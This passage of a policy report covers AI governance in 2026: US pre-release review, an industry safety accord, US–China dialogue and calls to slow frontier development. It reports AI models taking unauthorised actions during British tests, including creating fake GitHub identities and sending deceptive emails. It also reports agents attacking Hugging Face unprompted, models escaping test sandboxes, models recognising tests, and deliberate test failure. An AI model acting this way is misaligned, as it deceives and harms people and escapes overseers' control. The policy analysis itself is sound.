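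Offering antitrust protection to developers that regularly release model weights would give closed laboratories a reason to publish. Models would be tested before release, which cannot be reversed. But the protection is worth most to large companies whose cooperation might attract an antitrust case, and a small developer that already publishes its weights would gain little from it. Requiring regular releases also carries some risk, because an evaluator would be under pressure to pass a model when a deadline was close.

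Mishcon de Reya recommended that regulators consider capability and enforceable controls, not openness alone. In practice this is close to Amodei's position, but it gives regulators more room to ask whether a particular control can work once the weights are public.

These proposals are about law and trade, but each has consequences for who should have a seat in a safety forum.

| Position | What it implies for a seat |
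|---|---|
| Avoid restrictions on open weights (July letter) | Hear open-weight developers, researchers and the companies that use their models; bind developers only over demonstrated harms |
| Avoid federal approval of models (Sacks) | Let companies exchange information, but give the forum no power over releases |
| Restrict Chinese models (some American officials) | Leave out Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and deal with the danger through trade policy |
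| Test all sufficiently capable models (Amodei) | Bind every developer above the line, including Chinese ones; excuse developers of weaker models |
| Stage releases after testing | Bring in open-weight developers before they publish, along with security companies and hosting platforms |
| Exchange antitrust protection for open releases (Manhattan Institute) | Let large laboratories cooperate privately if they also publish tested models |
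| Regulate capability and controls (Mishcon de Reya) | Use the same entry threshold for open and closed developers, but ask them for different safeguards |

Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. He therefore has a strong reason to want Moonshot bound by an agreement, but his views on chips and distillation make it hard to imagine Anthropic sharing confidential findings with the company. The July signatories have more reason to want Moonshot heard, but their letter gives no reason to bind it before someone has demonstrated a harm.

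## The White House review scheme and accord

In July 2026, American officials were arguing about Chinese open-weight models and writing a voluntary scheme for testing American models before release. On 4 August they briefed large AI companies on the scheme, which exempted open-weight models. At the White House on 29 September, executives of six companies signed a separate safety accord that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had drafted. Both arrangements are national, but most large laboratories are American, so what the US government asks of them affects what they can offer an international forum.

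### The June order

President Trump signed the order behind the review scheme on 2 June. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had been due to sign a more far-reaching draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to prepare classified tests of how well models can hack. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of access before "trusted partners" receive the model, and help choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners also get the model before its general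 release.

The order rules out any compulsory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, but events that month made the word "voluntary" hard to take literally. In mid-June the government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) reports that at the end of the month OpenAI had to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, with officials approving each one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a system of "soft compliance". She argued that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer has no real room to refuse.

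### The August briefing

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, invited companies to review the framework on 4 August (SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026)). Gao counted more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. A source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026)). There is no public guest list, but all the companies reporters named were large.

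The scheme reportedly covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined the last two criteria. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) cites people familiar with the briefing who said the relevant capabilities were cybersecurity and hacking. They expected the scheme to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. Biological weapons, which Meta's safety framework covers, do not seem to count towards the threshold.

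Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials then reviews them in high-security environments that log all access. During the review, the developer's own staff may make only limited use of the model. This limit matters because companies often use a model internally well before selling it. But a company has no reason to submit a model it never plans to release, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

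The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass or deliberately fail them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the review procedure or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Critics with different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

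### Why the scheme exempts open weights

At the briefing, the administration told companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models (Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026)). It has given no public reason. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. But this lag cannot fully explain the exemption, because the scheme already leaves out any model that is not state-of-the-art. The exemption matters only when an open-weight model catches up, which is when a test before release would be most useful.

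A second possible reason is practical. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), which cited Reuters, officials said they would test only closed models that developers keep under tight control. Logged access and hand-picked partners suit a closed model better. But until release, Nvidia controls an open-weight model as completely as Anthropic controls Claude, so the government could examine it in the same way.

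Politics probably influenced the exemption too. The briefing took place 11 days after the July letter against restrictions on open weights, and Ramkumar described the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. The exemption may not last, as Gao reported that open-weight models were exempt for the time being, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that they could face review later if their capabilities jumped.

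Nolan pointed out that the exemption leaves the models that worry Washington most, those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, outside the review. Including open weights would not have solved this, since Moonshot is very unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. The government can test Chinese models once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then attackers can download them too. In practice, the exemption matters for American developers such as Nvidia, Meta and Ai2.

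### Relief for open developers, or a lost voice

The exemption spares open-weight developers a delay of up to 30 days and a good deal of contact with the security services. It may also help them catch up, because they can keep working on their own models while a closed rival is in review. The exemption is valuable even though the scheme is voluntary. Executives told Ramkumar that it would be risky to bypass the review, particularly if someone raised safety concerns about the model afterwards.

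Smaller and open-weight laboratories, by contrast, told Nolan they worried that a handful of dominant companies were shaping American rules in private, and that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

The worry about influence is well founded. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued that because the standard is vague, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would settle its meaning with the government, Xinhua reported. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia could speak up for open weights at the briefing, but all three have much larger budgets than a small laboratory. If the government later ends the exemption, small developers will face tests they had no part in designing. Those tests might also suit open-weight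 models poorly, for example by leaving out altered versions of a model.

The worry about approval is more speculative. The order creates no certificate, and the government does not plan to name the models it has reviewed, so a bank choosing between Claude and Nvidia's Nemotron would have no official list to consult. Still, a company bidding for government work could mention its review to the buyer, and a competitor with open weights might have nothing similar to offer.

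The exemption looks like a benefit for a large open-weight developer such as Nvidia, which avoids the review but still attended the briefing. A small open-weight developer gains little in practice, because its models are too weak for the scheme to cover anyway, and it lacks a voice. The simplest remedy would be to let open-weight developers volunteer for the scheme. In its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House wrote that it was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Letting open-weight developers join would make that easier to believe and would let the government examine some models before anyone could download them.

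### The effect on British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason, that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

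A delay for the British institute matters because a second tester can find things that the first one misses. Nolan reported that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not necessarily see the same behaviour, but a safety test should look for it. If British testers receive a model only after a 30-day American review, they may have little time to test it before release.

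This request undercuts the idea behind Sunak's session at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies discussed testing the next models together. It also treats open and closed models differently, which nobody seems to have intended. Once Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, the institute can test the model without permission from Washington or Beijing, whereas its early access to Claude depends on both Anthropic and the American government.

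### How Zuckerberg drafted the accord

In August the administration was also considering a national AI regulator. Industry would have run both models under discussion, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). One resembled FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Zuckerberg objected to the plan in a call with Trump in the week of 17 August (*Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan*, The News International, 2026). He argued that the people appointed should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to abandon the plan.

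The accord began about a month later, when Zuckerberg spoke with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for President Xi of China. Gold (2026) first reported this in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Huang helped win over other guests, and two people familiar with the meeting said he and administration officials had also worked on the text.

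The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's new term for AI, asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
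2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

Three of the four layers exist to check the first. All six signatories had also joined the Seoul commitments, which did not require an outside audit or a board committee, so these checks are an addition. But the four layers include neither a danger threshold nor a promise to stop development, both of which were central to the Seoul commitments, so a company could set up all four and still choose for itself how much risk to accept.

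The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quoted him describing it as "almost like a constitution". The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering this. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. That aim helps explain why it demands so little, since Anthropic had been asking for compulsory tests while Meta wanted as little regulation as possible.

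An open-weight developer can set up the last three layers as easily as a closed developer can, but the first is harder because it includes monitoring during deployment. The accord would have been more useful to open-weight developers if it had asked for an outside audit before publication.

### Who signed, and what followed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, now SpaceXAI. All of these companies except Anthropic release the weights of at least some models.

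| Company | Reported at the August briefing | Likely to face review | Signed the accord | Releases weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes, for closed models | Yes | Some models |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for closed models | Yes | Some models |
| Meta | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Some models |
| Nvidia | Yes | Open models exempt | Yes | Most models |
| SpaceXAI | No | Perhaps not | Yes | Some models |
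| Microsoft | Yes | Unclear | No | Some models |
| Amazon | No | Unclear | No | Some models |

Developers that publish their weights were evidently able to sign, but no smaller developer did, open or closed. A company of thirty people might struggle to pay for an internal checking team and an outside auditor, and it may have no independent directors to form a committee. Cohere or Mistral could probably afford the team and the auditor, but the accord came out of a lunch for American technology leaders, with no open call for signatures.

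Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are not publicly known. The companies are unlikely to object to voluntary commitments in general, because both signed the Seoul commitments and the European code and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Zuckerberg had only days to gather support, so they may have wanted more time to study the text. However, no other signatories seem to have been announced since.

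The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could overlap with the work of the Frontier Model Forum, which already includes four of the companies, but they would also include Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which are not Forum members. Foreign developers have no obvious way to join. Trump announced the accord while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

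In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's AI testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Its independence also matters abroad, because Britain has less reason to wait for an American review or rely on the result if the president's staff can influence the testers.

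## Chinese developers and the US–China dialogue

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but few have signed an international safety pledge. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and Minimax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed. No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or has signed the European code, though several have made promises inside China. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Developers do not seem to take part in those talks. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange due in November had taken place.

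The case for dealing with these companies has grown stronger as their models have improved. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the top Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Public benchmarks may overstate the Chinese models' abilities, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still four to five months behind in British tests of hacking. Even so, an agreement among American companies alone would only briefly delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

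### Promises made inside China

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, several of which had not signed the Seoul commitments.

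The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them before release, protect their data and infrastructure, tell the public more about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. A revised text in July 2025 added commitments to cooperate internationally and prevent frontier risks. No one seems to have independently checked each company's record, as METR did for the Seoul signatories, so it is hard to say how much the promises changed the companies' behavior.

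Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also releases open-weight models, has gone further on paper, publishing the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. Tse and colleagues adapted version 2.0 for open weights. The framework's red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early-warning signs that call for stronger safety and security measures. They cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

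| | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance's commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | 17 Chinese companies at launch | A state-backed laboratory and Concordia AI |
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | None | Red and yellow lines |
| Promise to stop | In extreme cases | None | Advises developers but binds none |
| What companies must publish | A safety framework | Information on safety practices and models' limits | Nothing |

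No signatory to the alliance's commitments promised to withhold a model that proved too dangerous, which makes them weaker than the Seoul text on the most important point. The Shanghai framework compares well with Western companies' documents and is broader than some. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its framework in April 2025, though Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September.

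The Shanghai laboratory also tested models from 2025 against the first version of its framework. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers. These results offer little reassurance about the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Tse and colleagues omitted loss of control from the risks in their version for open weights because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. They also mention that TC260, a Chinese national standards body, wants open-source developers and communities to agree on clearer rules about disclosing risks and prohibiting certain uses. The UN's scientific panel has called for shared danger thresholds, and the Shanghai red lines would be a reasonable place for Chinese and Western developers to start comparing their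 thresholds.

### The World AI Conference and China's proposed body

China promoted its own plan for international cooperation at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026. Officials had announced more than 1,400 guests and over 140 forums. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement there to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization at the 2025 conference, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia–Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

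Chinese officials describe the organisation as a way for countries to work together on innovation. Its members will be states, and the announcements so far don't seem to include seats for developers or requests that they test their models. At the conference, the Chinese government released an action plan covering eight areas, including security governance, computing and open ecosystems. For now the plan is closer to the later AI summits, which put access and development first, than to Sunak's session at Bletchley Park.

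Xi used the conference to present China as the leading advocate of open-source AI, and promised training programmes for developing countries. He also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which Quartz (2026) took as a reference to American controls on chip exports. Quartz calls the new organisation a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. A developer that joined a forum linked to either group could look as if it had taken a side.

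A smaller initiative may be more useful for frontier safety. In July CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. DeepSeek and OpenAI could both run a shared test without belonging to the same organisation, and others could repeat it on any model with public weights. The initiative's usefulness for safety would depend largely on whether the tests covered dangerous capabilities or only ordinary performance.

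### The summits of 2026

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and that they could begin within four to eight weeks. They took about four months to begin. Former American officials argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talking would help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

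AI came up at trade talks in New York on 20 September, where Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on the subject. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

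After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows slight differences between their texts. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November". The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement kept "AI".

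The agreement left most practical questions open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it remained unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Chinese expectations were more ambitious. A commentary linked to Chinese state media, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. It suggested three topics:

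- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard

The first two would give the incident channel some substance. The third would be difficult for an American administration that rejects global governance of AI.

Experts at a Brookings Institution event in October had more modest hopes. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped the talks would become regular and the governments would find a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now. He said the two countries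 see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data such a treaty would need.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Nobody outside the two governments could be sure when the next exchange would happen. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department responsible, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

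On 10 November Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was the closest any official statement about the dialogue had come to the Seoul commitments for developers.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). He also warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

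Bessent was more specific the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement covers military uses of AI, so it places no requirements on Moonshot or OpenAI when they release a model.

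It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counts as the promised exchange. US officials might say it does, since Bessent had linked the two. But there seems to be no public report that officials compared testing methods there or held a separate session before the end of the month. A 24 November commentary in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. Trump and Xi may discuss the subject again in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

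### Who speaks for each side

Economic officials have led the talks so far, which is an odd match for the subject. Bessent heads the American side, and He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, led the Chinese delegation in September. Quartz reported that China had wanted technical discussions instead of political ones, and that in July it was still deciding which ministries to send. Neither government has named a developer as a participant.

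American companies have better informal access than Chinese ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk attended the White House dinner for Xi, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A day earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. No Chinese developer seems to have had a comparable role in either event.

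The incident channel will depend on developers, even though diplomacy normally leaves them out. If a model escapes from a test at Alibaba, officials in Beijing will know only if Alibaba notices and reports it. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of their own models' escape only after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A government that promises to warn another quickly therefore needs companies to report incidents to it even sooner.

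Open weights make this even harder. If criminals ran a copy of Moonshot's Kimi model on rented servers and used it to attack an American hospital, Moonshot would have no record of what they did. The first warning would have to come from the hospital or the company renting out the servers. Moonshot could still help by identifying the model or explaining how it might have been altered, but only if investigators knew whom to call. A list of technical contacts at the main developers would be easy to add to a channel between governments.

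*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking to each other before an emergency happens. The same seems true of developers, who will find it difficult to judge a stranger's warning during an attack.

### Meetings outside government

Some Western developers have met Chinese experts without their governments. The Financial Times later reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere held private talks in Geneva in July and October 2023 with people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. The leading Chinese technology companies did not attend, and the participants published no agreement.

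Scientists have produced more in public. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on red lines that included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving their developers. Most of the participants were academics, who could not promise that any company would respect these red lines.

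A conference in Singapore in April 2025 came closer to a meeting of developers. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese institutions took part, and the conference produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for safety research. It covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after deployment. The participants could agree fairly easily because better tests help every developer and a research agenda does not restrict what anyone sells.

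Two workshops in 2026 dealt directly with open weights. Concordia AI co-hosted both, the first at a conference on safe AI in Paris and the second with the American research group FAR.AI during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Tse and colleagues drew on both workshops for their framework, and Stephen Casper, who led the Western study of unsolved problems in open-weight safety, commented on a draft. The framework is the most useful product of any of these meetings for open-weight developers, because Z.ai staff helped write it and it deals with the decision to publish a model.

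It is less clear how much Western companies contributed, because the framework acknowledges the workshops' participants without naming their companies. The framework does not commit Z.ai to anything, let alone Moonshot or DeepSeek. Informal meetings have worked well for producing methods and research priorities, but they have not yet produced a commitment that binds developers in both countries.

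### Beijing's own limits on access

Quartz reported in July that Chinese authorities had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. The discussion is somewhat at odds with Xi's praise for open source that same month. No public plan specifies whether such limits would stop companies from publishing weights, restrict paid services, or both. Chinese developers were still releasing strong models openly in November, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

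If Beijing stopped the release of model weights, fewer dangerous capabilities would reach criminals, and developers such as Moonshot could fix or withdraw their models as closed developers do. But foreign testers such as the British AI Security Institute would depend much more on what the companies and Beijing chose to reveal, so talks with these developers would become more valuable and harder to arrange.

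The policy would also create a problem for a forum built around open-weight developers, since Moonshot could become a closed developer within a few months if Beijing ordered it to. A forum that had invited Moonshot for its capabilities would not need to change anything.

### Whether to include Chinese developers directly

The best argument for including Chinese developers follows from the American government's aim. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors, and publishing a model's weights makes it available to all of them. He Lifeng can press Moonshot to delay a release, but Moonshot's engineers decide which tests to run and see the results first. In the same Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They would struggle to write sensible rules about that without consulting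 the people who do the work.

Developers could also exchange practical knowledge without first settling the wider disputes. Sheehan mentioned two problems that any laboratory would like to solve: how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a sandbox (a sealed computer environment) that a capable model cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic have had models escape from tests into real systems, and their experience could help Z.ai. Chinese developers, in turn, know more about preparing open-weight models for release.

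Security is the most serious objection. A test for biological or hacking skill can show where a model is strongest, which might interest China's armed forces as much as its safety researchers. The concern applies to test questions, successful attacks and details of unreleased models. It is weaker for general methods, such as a better way to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Participants could share only general methods, although officials and engineers would sometimes disagree about whether a finding counted as one.

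The dispute over distillation limits trust between companies more than between governments. Anthropic would be foolish to explain to Moonshot how it detects copying of Claude while the American government is accusing Moonshot of that copying. But Anthropic could still hear how Moonshot tests Kimi for biological risks without first resolving the dispute. Rivals in other industries compare accident reports while suing each other. A host could keep distillation off the agenda and leave it to courts and trade officials.

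State influence affects both what a Chinese company can say and what it can promise. Chan thought it important to have "that kind of green light from the top" before serious talks begin. A Moonshot employee would probably need official approval to attend talks in Geneva and might avoid admitting a failure that embarrassed Beijing. But a promise backed by Beijing might be firmer than the ones Mistral and Inflection made in Seoul, because the Chinese government has stronger ways of making a company keep it. American developers also answer to their government. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers.

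Export controls are a more immediate obstacle. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so an American company may need a licence to give it unpublished technical information. Published research is generally exempt, which is one reason open workshops are easier to hold than private exchanges. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the department again tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting.

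The chip controls could also make Chinese developers distrust requests for safety tests. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Bessent argued in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A company like Moonshot, which has already turned customers away for lack of computing power, could easily suspect that a request for more safety tests was another attempt to slow it down. It would have less reason for suspicion if American developers ran the same tests and published comparable results.

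These objections rule out full membership of a body like the Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange working attacks. They are much weaker against a technical meeting on public methods, held before the next release of Kimi or DeepSeek and hosted by an outside party such as Singapore. Only Beijing could realistically force Moonshot to withhold a model, but such a meeting could give the company better tests to run before it releases the weights.

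## Proposals to slow the leading laboratories

In 2026 staff at the large laboratories, followed by some of their chief executives, began asking for a way to slow down together. A company can test its models and publish a safety framework whatever its rivals do, but if it slows down alone, it mostly gives up its lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed slowing only the best models and leaving other developers free to catch up. On current estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best ones, this would gain a few months. A wider agreement could gain more time but would be harder to negotiate and check, and American competition law may be an obstacle to both.

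### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

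Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had also helped shape the wording.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it on 2 August. Very few came from smaller developers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) saved a copy of the first day's list, which has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everywhere else, including Microsoft and Amazon. Those 18 included John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab; Tantum Collins, chief executive of the London start-up Inherent; and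 a researcher at EleutherAI. One person each from Mistral, Imbue and humans& signed anonymously. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence signed later, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) also lists Hugging Face among the signatories' employers.

The low number of signatures from smaller developers is weak evidence of what they think, since they employ far fewer people. Only a small share of staff signed at the large laboratories too. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes figures of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, though many of the most senior researchers signed. But one anonymous employee cannot commit Mistral to anything, so a government that acted on the statement would still have to ask the smaller companies what they think.

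In their published comments, the signatories disagreed about the next step. Schulman hoped laboratories would start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately because she thought the risks too serious for voluntary promises. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed, reasoning that a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

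They also disagreed about who should take part. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the bigger danger. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he said had shown interest in cooperating. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that if the rules covered only public models, companies would keep their most advanced systems private, where outsiders could not scrutinize them.

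The text does not address these questions, which is probably why so many people could sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that it understated the danger. In its endorsement, OpenAI did mention working with other laboratories and "the open-source community", but did not say what either would be asked to do.

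### Amodei's plan to pace the leaders

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown to begin. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

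By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. He proposed three steps, each with different participants:

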